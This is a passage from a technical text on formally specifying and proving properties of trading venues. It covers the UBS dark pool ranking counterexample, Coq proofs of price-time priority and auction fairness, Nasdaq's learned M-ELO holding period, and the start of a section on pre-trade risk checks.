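The definitions for sell orders mirror these. With national quotes of $10.03 and $10.05, a buy order with a limit of $10.20 has an effective price of $10.05, the same as a market order. The two orders then rank by time, because a clause in the form treats all limit orders that could trade immediately as equal in price.

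If the modeller forgets to price one of the listed types, the tool rejects the model as incomplete. Rules written in English get no such check, so the Direct Edge rulebooks could leave the rank of a locking bid partly unspecified.

Some clauses translate into code almost word for word. Under the form, the pool makes no trades while the national best bid is above the best offer. It trades when the two are equal, unless a client has opted out for pegged orders. The model represents these rules with three named market conditions and a test of the client's setting. The clauses on ranking were much harder to translate.

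### Three orders that cannot form a queue

The form ranks firm orders by price and then time, and conditional indications by price, then quantity, then time. For orders with the same price and time, its tie-break is that "priority is given to Resident and IOC Orders over Conditional Indications". Resident orders wait in the book, and IOC (immediate-or-cancel) orders trade at once or are cancelled, so both are firm.

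Ignatovich and Passmore wrote these clauses as a function that takes two orders and returns whether one outranks the other. Within two seconds the tool found a counterexample, with three orders on the same side, showing that the function could not sort an order book. The prices and time stamps below come from the paper. The sizes are illustrative, but order 2 must be larger than order 3.

| | Type | Effective price | Time stamp | Size |
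| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 1 | Firm order | 10.0 | 237 | 400 |
| Order 2 | Conditional indication | 10.0 | 237 | 500 |
| Order 3 | Conditional indication | 10.0 | 236 | 300 |

All three have the same effective price, so the other clauses decide:

- Order 1 outranks order 2. They arrived at the same time, and the tie-break puts firm orders ahead of indications.
- Order 2 outranks order 3. Both are indications, so quantity comes before time, and order 2 is larger.
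- Order 1 does not outrank order 3. One is firm and the other is an indication, so time decides, and order 3 is older.

A ranking is transitive if, whenever *a* outranks *b* and *b* outranks *c*, *a* also outranks *c*. Ranking numbers by size is transitive, for example. The pool's ranking function is not transitive, because order 1 outranks order 2, order 2 outranks order 3, and order 3 outranks order 1. Whichever of the three the pool puts first, another one outranks it.

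A sorting program would still produce a queue, but the queue could depend on an irrelevant detail, such as how the program happened to store the orders. For example, a simple program might compare neighbours, swap any pair in the wrong sequence and stop when it finds none. If it receives the orders as 1, 2, 3, it finds both neighbouring pairs correct and stops with order 1 in front. It also finds nothing to swap in 2, 3, 1, which leaves order 2 in front, or in 3, 1, 2, which leaves order 3 in front.

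Imandra has published the ranking part of the model as an online notebook, which shows how unrealistic a first counterexample can be. The tool first found a case with a national best bid of 2,439 and a best offer of minus 2,437, because the model did not yet assume that prices are positive or that the bid is normally below the offer. After the modellers added these and similar conditions, the tool took 0.028 seconds to find a second case in a plausible market. That case still includes an indication with no shares left, which the pool would presumably have removed, but the ranking would also fail if the two indications had two shares and one share.

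The second case also helps locate the fault. Ignatovich and Passmore call the tie-break clause the "culprit", but it plays no role in the notebook's example, because the firm order arrived before the larger indication and ranks ahead of it on time alone. The circle arises because the function compares two indications by size but compares an indication with a firm order by time, so UBS could still have an unsortable book after deleting the tie-break.

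### The venue, the filing or the reading

Ignatovich and Passmore call the form ambiguous and accept that their model may differ from what UBS intended. They do not claim that UBS's matching program was broken.

The form does not state how a firm order ranks against an indication that arrived at a different time. The modellers assumed that the earlier one goes first. This is a natural reading, since a tie-break for equal times suggests that orders are ranked by time first. But the clause about quantity concerns sending invitations, and the pool might have kept one list for matching firm orders and another for invitations, in which case the three orders need never compete in one queue.

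UBS's later public Form ATS-N partly supports the reading with separate steps. According to the unofficial copy in Sapinover's *UBS ATS*, the pool first matches firm orders with each other by price and time. It will then "combine and sort all remaining orders and CIs" to decide whom to invite. If the pool already worked this way in 2015, trades between firm orders had a sound ranking, and only the invitations were in doubt. However, the later form still describes a combined list with one rule for orders and another for indications. Its item on order types gives no rule for comparing the two, so a modeller starting from that item would have the same problem.

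The filing was defective as a specification, but nobody outside UBS can tell whether the venue itself was defective. The venue's program must have put orders in some queue, using either a rule missing from the form or an unstable sort. The case study has no evidence about how the pool ranked real orders, so it doesn't support the claim in *Region Decomposition*, a later page of Imandra's documentation, that the flaw leads to "potentially significant violation of regulatory directives".

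One repair is to put firm orders ahead of indications at the same price, then rank firm orders by time, and indications by size and then time. This ranking cannot be circular, because each test only separates orders that tied on all the previous ones. It puts order 1 ahead of order 3, even though order 3 came first. Ranking everything by price and then time also avoids a circle, but puts order 3 ahead of order 1. UBS, rather than the modeller, should make this choice because it affects real traders.

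The modellers also made mistakes. In the notebook, a comment correctly gives the priority of indications as price, quantity and then time, but the function below it stops at quantity, so two indications of equal price and size tie regardless of when they arrived. The form also has a setting, Enable Conditionals, that allows a waiting order to trade with indications. In the published code, the setting appears to do the reverse, blocking the trade when the first order of the pair is an indication. Neither mistake affects the ranking counterexample. But a theorem about this model would have applied to the model with its mistakes, and a proof tool cannot detect that the code disagrees with a PDF. Someone, preferably not the person who wrote the model, has to compare it with the filing clause by clause.

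In a letter about the trading venue IEX, Aesthetic Integration proposed that operators write their rules in a mathematically precise language from the start, which would avoid the translation. The company sells such a language, so it would benefit. Still, UBS would then have had to decide how order 1 ranks against order 3 before filing.

### Two situations, one outcome

UBS's undisclosed natural-only restriction motivated another of the four properties. In a dark pool, a buyer and a seller with compatible prices may fail to trade for many legitimate reasons. The 2015 form lets clients refuse to trade with their own orders, with UBS's own account, in anything but round lots, or below a minimum quantity, among other restrictions. A single missed trade is therefore not suspicious, so Ignatovich and Passmore compare two situations instead.

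Let *d*(*s*) stand for every fact about situation *s* that the disclosed restrictions depend on, and let *trade*(*s*) be true if the best buy and best sell orders trade. For all pairs of situations *s* and *s*′ in which the prices are compatible, the property is

if *d*(*s*) = *d*(*s*′), then *trade*(*s*) = *trade*(*s*′).

If two situations are the same in every disclosed respect but only one leads to a trade, something undisclosed made the difference. Suppose an algorithm's sell order meets a pension fund's bid in one situation and a market maker's bid in the other. The bids have the same price and size, and no disclosed restriction distinguishes them. With the natural-only restriction on, only the pension fund's bid leads to a trade. This pair is a counterexample, and the verifier could find it even if nobody suspected that UBS was sorting its subscribers into natural and non-natural.

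The paper reports no result for this property. A proof would have shown almost nothing, because a model built from the filing contains only disclosed restrictions. The property is much more useful to an engineer inside the bank who models the code.

The property also doesn't cover unfairness in how a venue calculates the model's inputs. By 2015, UBS's form divided orders into four source categories, and the model lets an order refuse to trade with a chosen category. One category contained orders from firms "determined by UBS" to show low-to-neutral reversion, a measure of how prices move after a trade. The category is a disclosed fact, so it belongs in *d*(*s*). If UBS put two similar firms into different categories for a bad reason, the property would still hold. To cover this, the model has to include how UBS grades firms as well as how it matches orders.

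It is hard to list every fact that a price may depend on. Aesthetic Integration's slides *Transparent Order Priority and Pricing* (2015) describe an attempt to prove that a client's identity never affects the price of a trade. The company compared two states of an exchange whose best bids and best offers differed only in who had sent them, and required the price to be the same in both. Its tool found a counterexample, although the exchange was behaving properly. When the best bid and the best offer were both market orders, neither had a price, so the exchange switched to an auction. The auction price depended on orders further back in the book, which the property had not required to match.

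The company added that requirement and proved the new theorem, but it is narrower than the original English sentence. The theorem requires the rest of the two books to be exactly equal, including the senders' identities, so it shows only that the senders of the two best orders cannot affect the price. An exchange that used the identity of the third order's sender to set the price could still satisfy it.

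### A priority property that failed

Ignatovich and Passmore expressed the rule against queue-jumping roughly as the property that order 1 should trade before order 2 if its effective price is at least as aggressive and the two orders have the same arrival time, quantity and crossing restrictions. A more aggressive price is higher for a buyer and lower for a seller. The tool found a counterexample involving a setting called PegLimitConstraintMode.

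The setting affects orders pegged to the midpoint that also have a limit. Suppose the national quotes are $10.00 and $10.10, so the midpoint is $10.05. Order 1 is a buy order pegged to the midpoint with a limit of $10.03, so its effective price is $10.03. Order 2 is an ordinary buy order with a limit of $10.02. If a seller will accept $10.02, order 1 should trade first, and normally does. But if its owner has set the mode to 2, order 1 will not trade while its limit is below the midpoint, so it stays in the book and order 2 trades instead. The condition that both orders share the same restrictions doesn't rule out this case, because order 2 could have the same setting and be unaffected by it.

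Nobody has jumped the queue here, since order 1's owner asked for this and the form describes the setting. The property was too strong and needs a condition that order 1 can trade in the current market. It is safer to define that condition by naming the disclosed restrictions one by one, so that passing over order 1 for any other reason produces a counterexample. If the condition were instead that no restriction of any type blocks the order, the property would also allow the natural-only restriction as a reason for passing over order 1, and the UBS pool of 2010 would have satisfied it.

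The wording has a separate problem that the paper does not discuss. Two identical buy orders satisfy all its conditions whichever one is treated as order 1, so each would have to trade before the other. The version in the company's slides avoids this by requiring order 1 to be the older.

Imandra's current documentation advises users to treat a counterexample as a reason to refine the model, the property or both. That is sensible, but a venue could keep adding exceptions until the proof succeeded, so readers need to see the final property, not just a statement that it was proved.

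### What the law counts as a sub-penny order

The remaining property concerns prices in fractions of a cent. In words, it is that whatever state the venue starts in, once it has processed every message and made every possible trade, no order in the book has a sub-penny price. (The paper leaves out the exception for stocks below a dollar to keep the presentation simple.)

This does not match the law. In footnote 9 of its order against UBS, the SEC allows a pool to rank a midpoint peg at a half-cent price, but not an order "explicitly denominated" in that price, which is the kind UBS's router sent.

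With national quotes of $30.00 and $30.03, the midpoint is $30.015. The table compares the law with two properties that depend only on an order's effective price.

| Buy order | Effective price | Lawful? | "Whole cents only" | "Whole cents or the midpoint" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of $30.01 | $30.01 | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| Pegged to the midpoint | $30.015 | Yes | Forbids | Allows |
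| Limit of $30.015 | $30.015 | No | Forbids | Allows |
| Pegged to the bid plus 10% of the spread | $30.003 | No | Forbids | Forbids |

The property "whole cents only" forbids a lawful order, and "whole cents or the midpoint" allows an unlawful one. No property of the effective price alone can classify every order correctly, because two orders in the table have the same price and only one of them is lawful. The property has to refer to how the order got its price. Checking only the limit price the trader entered would separate those two orders but miss the last one in the table, a PrimaryPegPlus order.

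The property also applies only to the book after matching has finished, whereas Rule 612 forbids a venue to "display, rank, or accept" an unlawful order. UBS's router sent its faulty orders as immediate-or-cancel, so each one traded or was cancelled at once. None of them would have been in the book after matching, so the property could have held while the pool accepted millions of them. Any invariant about orders in the book has this gap unless "in the book" includes orders that the pool is still trying to match.

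For a stock at a dollar or more, a better specification has two parts:

1. The pool rejects every incoming order that has an explicit price, including the limit on a pegged order, which is not a whole number of cents.
2. Whenever the pool ranks an order, its effective price is a whole number of cents, or the order is pegged to exactly the midpoint.

Neither part restricts the price of a trade. In its footnote, the SEC quotes its earlier explanation that a sub-penny trade is lawful if it results from a midpoint calculation or price improvement, as long as no unlawful order led to it. In its form, however, UBS promised that sub-penny *executions* would occur only at the midpoint. A modeller who copied that sentence would be checking trades instead of the orders that the rule covers.

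### Rules in place of functions

The Imandra model is a set of functions that calculate what the venue does next. In *Formalization of Automated Trading Systems in a Concurrent Linear Framework*, Cervesato, Khan and colleagues (2019) wrote their model as a set of rules in linear logic. Using a fact in a linear logic proof consumes it, whereas ordinary logic lets a proof reuse the same fact any number of times. This suits a market because an order should no longer exist once it has traded in full.

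The state of their system consists of facts such as the queue of incoming orders, the queue of waiting orders at each price, and the list of prices with waiting orders. Each rule consumes some facts and produces others. When an incoming limit order can trade, one of five rules applies. If it is for the same number of shares as the first waiting order, both are removed. If it is larger, the waiting order is removed and the remainder is processed again as an incoming order. Each of these two cases needs two rules, because when the last order at a price is removed, its price must also be removed from the list. If the incoming order is smaller, the waiting order shrinks and keeps its place in the queue. The system has 17 rules in total, including those for adding limit orders to the book, handling market orders and cancelling orders.

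Cervesato and colleagues proved that the best bid is always below the best offer and that every trade takes place at one of those two prices. The first property and its rule-by-rule argument are the same as for the toy pool. Their framework can run the model but cannot express such properties, so they worked partly on paper and partly in Twelf, a related proof tool. They left price-time priority for later.

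Cervesato and colleagues report that market and immediate-or-cancel orders were easy to add, since adding an order type mostly means adding rules. The model lets orders join the queue in any sequence, so the proofs cover every sequence. Imandra flags an order type with no price, but this model gives no such warning about a forgotten rule. It just stops when it reaches a situation that no rule covers. Because they modelled a typical exchange rather than a particular venue, with no pegged orders and no NBBO, they did not have to model the clauses that caused the trouble at UBS.

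The paper's printed rules contain a small error that neither proof could catch. According to the text, when a market order is larger than the first waiting order, the remainder continues to trade at the best available price. In the printed rule, the remainder instead returns to the queue as a limit order, with a price that the paper describes as never used for market orders. Suppose that unused price is zero and someone sends a market order to buy 300 shares when the best offer is for 100. The other 200 shares would join the book as a bid at zero instead of trading with the next seller. This may only be a misprint, but both proved properties hold despite it, because the bid is still below the offer and the one trade took place at the offer.

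### An order whose waiting time is learned

People wrote down all the rules discussed so far, but that is only partly true of an order type the SEC approved in September 2023. Markets Media's *Nasdaq’s AI Order Type Approved by SEC* (2023) reported that Nasdaq called it the first exchange order type powered by artificial intelligence.

Nasdaq's Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, is a hidden order at the midpoint that must wait through a holding period before trading. The wait is meant to protect patient investors from traders who react to price changes within a fraction of a millisecond. The holding period was half a second in 2018 and ten milliseconds from 2020. In the version described in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023), a machine-learning model sets a separate period for each stock. Every 30 seconds, the model uses 142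 types of data to keep the period the same or to raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. Nasdaq retrains the model weekly and does not need SEC approval when the weights change.

It is better to leave the learned part out of the formal model and allow *any* of the five permitted moves each time. Whatever an engineer proves then holds for every move the learned model could output, before and after retraining. Writing the learned weights into the formal model would be laborious, and the result would be out of date within a week.

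The holding period starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds and must stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds in normal conditions. Since it moves in multiples of 0.25, it can take only ten values. An attempt to prove that it stays in this range would fail if the formal model had no rule for changes that would cross these limits, because a cut of 0.5 from 0.25 gives a negative wait. The engineer has to specify whether the exchange rejects such a change or reduces it to fit the limits.

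Nasdaq also wanted no order to become eligible to trade later than one that arrived after it. It therefore applies any change in the holding period to orders that are already waiting, counting from when they arrived. If *h*(*t*) is the holding period at time *t*, an order that arrived at time *a* becomes eligible as soon as *t* − *a* ≥ *h*(*t*). If X arrived before Y, then at the moment Y becomes eligible, X has waited longer than Y and therefore longer than *h*(*t*), so X is eligible too. The proof doesn't depend on how *h* varies, so it would work for a learned, random or malicious model.

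If each order kept the holding period that was in force when it arrived, the property would fail. For example, say order X arrives at 0 ms, when the period is 2 ms. The period drops to 1.5 ms at 0.1 ms, and order Y arrives at 0.2 ms. Y then becomes eligible at 1.7 ms, before X does at 2 ms.

Trading halts are an exception. After a halt, each waiting order starts a new 12-millisecond period, but only once the midpoint is within its limit. An earlier order with a strict limit can therefore start its period after a later order with a looser limit, and the property has to allow for this.

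The protective rules around the learned model are ordinary code, and an engineer can specify them exactly. After each change in the NBBO, the system compares the midpoint's range over the previous three seconds with a threshold calculated from the day before. If the range exceeds the threshold, the holding period rises to 12 milliseconds for at least 750 milliseconds. It also goes to 12 milliseconds if the model fails to send a decision. According to the SEC's order, Nasdaq must get approval before it changes the data types, the range, the size or frequency of the moves, or the conditions for the 12-millisecond period. The formal model would hold almost exactly these things fixed.

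Nobody can prove in the same way that the learned model chooses *well*. *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes* (Kafkes, Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) argues that a learned timer can raise the share of orders filled while reducing "mark-outs", a measure of how far prices move against a trader after a trade. Nasdaq reported that the share filled rose 20.3% and mark-outs fell 11.4% in simulations based on data from early 2022, with training on 380 of 6,257 stocks. These results are statistical evidence about similar markets, whereas a proof has to cover every market, including those where a short wait turns out badly. Fairness between firms is partly provable, because all M-ELOs in a stock share one holding period at any moment. Whether that period suits some firms better than others has to be tested with data, and Nasdaq did this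 by comparing results for the firms behind more than 95% of M-ELO activity.

The properties an engineer can prove about a venue depend heavily on which rule contains the part that nobody can specify exactly. Nasdaq's model changes how long everyone waits but not the order of the queue. UBS later added Adaptive Cross to its pool, which gives some orders extra priority when a score passes a threshold. According to the copy of the form on Sapinover's site, the pool ranks orders by effective price, then by this priority, and then by time. If the formal model lets the score take any value, price-time priority does not hold, because a newer order can pass an older one at the same price. An engineer could still prove that a better price always ranks first, and that time decides between orders at the same price when neither has the extra priority.

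## Proving that a matching algorithm follows price-time priority

Cervesato and colleagues proved that the best bid in their model is always below the best offer, but they left price-time priority for later. Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, proved both properties for continuous trading, in which an exchange tries to match each order as soon as it arrives. They also proved that these two properties and a third, which they call conservation, determine who trades with whom and for how many shares. They checked all of their proofs with the theorem prover Coq.

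### Three properties of a matching engine

An order in the model is a list of four whole numbers:

(id, timestamp, quantity, price).

Each order has a unique id, an arrival timestamp, a limit price in the smallest unit of currency, and a quantity of at least one. No two orders have the same timestamp, and no field identifies the sender.

A bid *b* and an offer *a* are tradable if price(*b*) ≥ price(*a*). One bid is more competitive than another if its price is higher, or if the prices are equal and its time stamp is earlier. Among offers, a lower price is more competitive, and ties again go to the earlier time stamp.

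The matching engine takes the current book and one instruction, which is to buy, to sell or to delete an order. It produces a set of matches and a new book. Each match consists of a bid, an offer and a number of shares. Call the old book, with the new order added or the deleted one removed, the available orders. If the old book contains no tradable pair, the engine must satisfy three properties:

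- Positive bid-ask spread: in the new book, every bid has a lower price than every offer.
- Price-time priority: if an order trades, every more competitive available order on the same side trades in full.
- Conservation: each match pairs a tradable bid and offer, no order trades more than its quantity, and the new book contains exactly the available orders minus the shares they traded. Any order that remains keeps its id, time stamp and price.

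In symbols, priority among offers means that for all available offers *a* and *a*′,

if *a* ≻ *a*′ and *a*′ trades, then traded(*a*) = quantity(*a*),

where *a* ≻ *a*′ means that *a* is more competitive. Positive spread is the toy pool's invariant under another name.

Suppose three offers are waiting: F for 100 shares at $9.99, G for 300 shares at $10.00, and H, which arrived after G, for 200 shares at $10.00. A bid for 450 shares at $10.00 arrives. The first row below shows the correct result, and each of the other rows shows the result from an engine with one fault.

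| Engine | Bought from F | From G | From H | Left in the book | Property broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100 | 300 | 50 | H with 150 | None |
| Stops too early | 100 | 300 | 0 | H with 200, and a bid for 50 at $10.00 | Positive spread |
| Ranks the later offer first | 100 | 150 | 200 | G with 150 | Price-time priority |
| Forgets to reduce H | 100 | 300 | 50 | H with 200 | Conservation |

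Each faulty engine breaks only one of the three properties, so a specification that left out any one of them would accept a faulty engine. The last engine produces the right trades this time, but if another bid for 200 shares arrives at $10.00, it will have sold 250 shares for an owner who offered 200.

### Why only one result is possible

By the maximum-matching lemma, an engine with positive spread and conservation always trades as many shares as the available orders allow, so these two properties are enough to determine the total volume.

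To see why, suppose a bid arrives. Nothing in the old book could trade, so every match must involve the new bid. If the engine traded fewer shares than possible, part of the bid would remain unfilled, and so would part of some offer it could trade with. By conservation, both remainders would be in the new book at their original prices, where they would form a tradable pair and contradict positive spread. The same argument applies to an arriving offer with the roles of bid and offer swapped, and a deletion cannot cause a trade.

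Price-time priority then determines which offers supply the shares. Suppose two engines satisfy all three properties but respond differently to the same bid. They trade the same total, so if offer *a* sells more under engine 1, some other offer *a*′ must sell more under engine 2. One of these offers is more competitive than the other. If it is *a*, engine 2 breaks priority by trading *a*′ without filling *a*. If it is *a*′, engine 1 breaks priority by trading *a* without filling *a*′. Every offer must therefore sell the same number of shares under both engines, and conservation then makes the new books identical. This result, the local uniqueness theorem, ignores whether an engine reports a trade of 300 shares as one match or as three matches of 100.

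The global uniqueness theorem extends the result to any sequence of instructions by induction. Both engines start with an empty book, and if their books agree after *k* instructions, the local theorem implies that they agree after *k* + 1. The proof also has to show at each step that the book has no tradable pair and that no ids or time stamps repeat, because the local theorem requires these conditions.

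It is usually hard to tell whether a list of properties is complete. The toy pool's invariant, for instance, also holds for an engine that discards every order. Garg and Sarswat's three properties, however, fully specify the quantities. A regulator can therefore run a verified program on an exchange's orders and treat any difference in the matches as a fault in the exchange's matching or records.

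Uniqueness also helps show that a client's identity never affects a trade, which Aesthetic Integration had trouble proving. The theorem allows only one result for a given set of ids, time stamps, quantities and prices, so if an engine satisfies the three properties, replacing one sender with another cannot change how much anyone trades.

However, the theorem does not determine the price of a trade, because a match in the model has no price. In the example, the buyer could pay $9.99 or $10.00 for F's 100 shares, and an engine that charged favored clients the lower price and everyone else the higher one would satisfy all three properties. Garg and Sarswat suggest the offer's limit as one possible convention, but they also represent a market order to sell as an offer with a limit of zero, so under that convention its shares would sell for $0. A venue needs another property to govern prices,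 such as a requirement that each trade take place at the limit of the order that was already waiting.

Klinck, Poulos and colleagues write price-time priority, partial fills and the conservation of assets directly as logical constraints in an order book that runs on a blockchain. They do this because a step-by-step matching program is harder to verify, and they value ease of verification over speed.

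### A program that satisfies all three

The uniqueness theorems do not show that an engine satisfying the properties exists. Under the circular ranking in the UBS case study, for example, no engine could satisfy them. A sell order too small to fill all three buyers would break priority if it traded with any of them, and would break positive spread if it waited in the book. Garg and Sarswat's correctness theorem shows that their own properties are consistent by giving an algorithm that satisfies them. The algorithm works like the toy pool, with time stamps to break ties. An arriving offer trades with the most competitive bid, then the next, until it has no shares left or no remaining bid is high enough.

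The proof is by induction on the number of waiting bids. With no bids, nothing trades and the properties hold. Otherwise, the algorithm starts with the best bid, and either matching ends there or that bid is filled and the same problem remains with one fewer bid. Priority holds because the algorithm never moves to the next bid until it has filled the best one. Garg and Sarswat used the Coq version to extract an OCaml program that anyone can run.

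That program keeps its book as a sorted list, so inserting one order can require stepping past thousands of others. Garg and Sarswat (2024), in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, replaced the lists with red-black trees, which keep entries sorted but need far fewer steps to find a place. For a million random orders, the running time fell from almost 54 minutes to 10 seconds. They proved that the new program gives exactly the same matches as the old one after every instruction, so the old proof of the three properties also covers the new program.

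Garg and Sarswat had expected the change to be straightforward, because Coq's standard library already included red-black trees with proofs. But the library's theorem about inserting an entry covered only the entry's key. If the key is an order's id, the theorem guarantees that the tree contains an order with that id, but not that the order's price and quantity are unchanged. Garg and Sarswat had to work through the library's code and prove the stronger statement themselves. The code was correct, but a user who knew only that the library was verified could have relied on a property that nobody had proved.

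### Auctions that match everyone together

Exchanges such as NYSE and Nasdaq often open and close the day with a call auction, which collects orders for a fixed period and then matches them all at once. Sarswat and Singh (2020), in *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets*, formalized these auctions in Coq two years before Garg and Sarswat did the same for continuous trading. They defined three properties of the resulting trades. Fairness requires that no order trades while a more competitive one on the same side goes unfilled. Uniform price requires all trades to take place at one price. Individual rationality requires the price of each trade to lie between the seller's limit and the buyer's.

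Auction designers would also like to trade as many shares as possible, and this can conflict with a uniform price. Suppose there are four orders for 100 shares each:

| Bids | Offers |
| --- | --- |
| $10.04 | $10.03 |
| $10.01 | $10.00 |

Matching the two orders in each row trades 200 shares. But no single price works for both trades, because the first seller will accept no less than $10.03 and the second buyer will pay no more than $10.01. At a uniform price, only 100 shares can trade, by matching the $10.04 bid with the $10.00 offer.

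More volume isn't necessarily better for the traders. If the limits reflect what the shares are worth to them, they gain one cent a share on each trade in the larger matching, or $2 in total. In the smaller one, they gain four cents a share on a single trade, or $4.

Sarswat and Singh also proved that, for any price *p*, the volume of a matching cannot exceed the number of shares bid for at *p* or more plus the number offered at *p* or less. Every trade counts towards at least one of these numbers, because if the bid is below *p*, the seller's limit must be below *p* too. In the example, the upper bound at $10.02 is 100 + 100 = 200 shares.

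Garg and Sarswat note in *The Exchange Problem* that requiring a matching to be fair never reduces the volume traded, whereas requiring a uniform price can. The proof turns any matching into a fair one of the same size. It lists the trades from the lowest price to the highest and reassigns the sales to offers in order, starting with the most competitive, without changing the buyers, prices or quantities. Each new seller can accept the price because the offers with limits at or below any given price include at least as many shares as the trades at or below it. A second pass reassigns the buyers in the same way.

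The Coq work includes a verified program for each goal. The program that maximizes volume at a single price pairs the highest bid with the lowest offer, then the next highest with the next lowest, for as long as the pairs can trade. The program that maximizes volume when prices may differ pairs the highest bid with the highest offer at or below its price, which saves cheaper offers for lower bids, and then makes the result fair. Sarswat and Singh proved these programs correct for orders of one share each, ranked by price alone. With Raja, they extended the work to orders of any size in *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021). *Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) simplified the definitions and made the programs faster.

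These auctions also have a uniqueness theorem, but it is weaker. Any two fair matchings with the same total volume give each order the same number of shares, though not always the same trading partners. If there are bids for 100 and 200 shares and offers of 100 and 200, all at one price, every order trades in full whether the small bid buys from the small offer or the large one. In continuous trading the partners are fixed because every match involves the new order. Garg and colleagues also proved the converse, that a matching is fair if it gives every order the same quantity as a fair one. An exchange's auction can therefore be checked by comparing each order's traded quantity with the verified program's output, but its prices need a separate check.

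The theorems do not determine which uniform price to choose. In the four-order example, Sarswat and Singh's program uses the limit of the last buyer to trade, $10.04, while Garg and colleagues' program uses the last seller's, $10.00. Both programs have complete proofs. Lowering the price from $10.04 to $10.00 transfers the entire $4 gain from the seller to the buyer. At $10.04 the seller who missed out would have been willing to sell, and at $10.00 the buyer who missed out would have been willing to buy. At $10.02 neither would have wanted to trade. If an exchange's rules specify how to choose the price, a proof about its auction must also cover that rule.

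### The size of the proofs

| Proof | What it covers | Lines of Coq | Lemmas and theorems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garg and Sarswat (2022) | Continuous trading | 6,000 | 250 |
| Garg and Sarswat (2024) | Faster program for continuous trading | 1,500 added | About 100, including definitions |
| Garg and colleagues | Call auctions | 9,000 | 450 |

The figures are approximate, and the later proofs partly reuse earlier ones. Even so, the figures are large for algorithms that fit on a page. Much of the work goes into steps that a person would hardly notice. For example, Sarswat and Singh describe a proof by induction that failed when two bids had the same price, because the procedure could use one in place of the other, leaving the matching with a bid no longer on the list. They avoided this by reasoning about the list of prices instead of the list of bids.

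An exchange could use one of these results without repeating the work if its rules matched those in the theorem, but few venues have rules that simple.

### Orders that change while they wait

Sarswat and Singh, and later Garg and Sarswat, cite NYSE Arca's failure to execute certain orders as a reason for their work. These were apparently the midpoint orders that were left waiting when the best bid equalled the best offer. The model has no midpoint and no national best bid and offer (NBBO), so it could not have been used to show that these orders should trade.

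Pegging and price sliding change an order's price, and sometimes its time stamp, while the order waits. The conservation property forbids both changes. If a pool moves a pegged bid from $10.04 to $10.06, the original order disappears from the model and an order that no one submitted appears.

When an owner asks to change an order, Garg and Sarswat replace the request with a deletion followed by a new order. The same replacement would work when the venue makes the change, as it did for the toy pool. The model would need the NBBO as an input, in the form the venue received it, and a rule that gives each order's new price and time stamp whenever the NBBO moves. If an order can trade at a price other than the one that sets its rank, the list of four numbers needs a fifth.

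The global uniqueness theorem assumes that time stamps increase from one instruction to the next, so it does not cover an order that returns with its old time stamp, as Hide Not Slide bids could on EDGA. This gap looks fixable, because the proof uses the assumption only to ensure that no two orders in the book share a time stamp, and deleting an order frees its time stamp for reuse.

A harder problem arises when one change in the NBBO moves several orders. Suppose pegged bids X and Y, for 100 shares each, wait in a dark pool at $10.04, and X arrived first. An offer of 100 shares waits at $10.05. The midpoint rises to $10.06, and the pool deletes and re-enters Y before X. Y buys all 100 shares, leaving none for X. Each step satisfies all three properties, because X is still priced at $10.04 when Y trades. The specification needs a further property, such as that the pool reprices the most competitive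 orders first. Another option is to treat each change in the NBBO as a small call auction, since it can make many orders tradable at once.

Hidden orders and the extra priority that UBS's Adaptive Cross gives are easier extensions because they affect only the ranking. The uniqueness argument requires that one of any two orders outrank the other, which remains true when orders are ranked by price, then display, then time. The algorithm also still works because the best-ranked order has the best price.

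The uniqueness proof does not hold for a venue that lets orders set a minimum quantity. Suppose an offer of 400 shares waits at $9.99, and another of 100 shares waits at $10.00, whose owner refuses to sell fewer than 100. A bid at $10.00 for 450 shares arrives. Under price-time priority, it takes the first 400 but cannot buy the last 50 from the second offer. Buying 350 from the first and 100 from the second would fill the bid but break priority. The maximum-matching lemma, which the uniqueness proof depends on, is therefore false for this venue. Garg and Sarswat list two other open cases: iceberg orders, whose priority depends on more than price and time, and NYSE's parity rules.

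### Time stamps and optimizers

The theorems take the time stamps as given. If the program that receives orders stamps one firm's orders a millisecond early, the engine will rank them ahead of orders that arrived first and still satisfy price-time priority. Garg and Sarswat acknowledge this limit and mention LIBRA, a system by Mavroudis and Melton that addresses the problem by adding randomness to the way orders reach the engine. A proof about the engine alone has to include fair time stamps as an environment assumption.

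The call-auction theorems likewise start from two finished lists of orders, so they would not have covered the failure in Nasdaq's Facebook auction.

Price-time priority is also the wrong specification for some venues. OneChronos, a US alternative trading system, runs frequent auctions in which an optimization program chooses the trades, and a trader can make one order conditional on another. Suppose one trader bids $50.10 for stock P on condition that she can sell stock Q at the same time, and another bids $50.05 for P with no conditions. If nobody will buy Q, the venue has to pass over the higher bid. This violates the Coq work's definition of fairness, although the first trader asked for it. A verifier would instead have to prove that every set of trades the program chooses respects all the limits and conditions. If the venue promises the best available set, the verifier would also have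 to prove that no other valid set scores higher on the venue's stated objective.

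## Specifying and proving pre-trade risk checks

Matching rules do not stop ruinous orders, so Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to run pre-trade risk checks. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, six months after a "flash crash" took about 1,000 points off the Dow Jones Industrial Average within minutes (Fortune, 2016). The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (ATS), including those that let customers use their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

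The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what such a broker must do. The broker's credit and capital thresholds apply "in the aggregate" to each customer and to the broker itself, so checking each order separately is not enough. The controls must prevent bad orders from being entered, not just report them afterwards. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify every year that they comply.

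The nearest European counterpart, a rule derived from the EU's MiFID II directive and quoted in the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup, requires "appropriate trading thresholds and limits" and systems that prevent erroneous orders. (The Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA, supervises large banks and investment firms in the UK.)

Neither rule contains any numbers. The broker chooses its own thresholds, and regulators judge later whether they were appropriate. A proof can establish that a program enforces a limit of 10,000 shares, but not that 10,000 was a sensible choice.

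### A position limit as an invariant

Suppose a broker wants to limit how many shares of one stock a customer can hold. The model needs four numbers:

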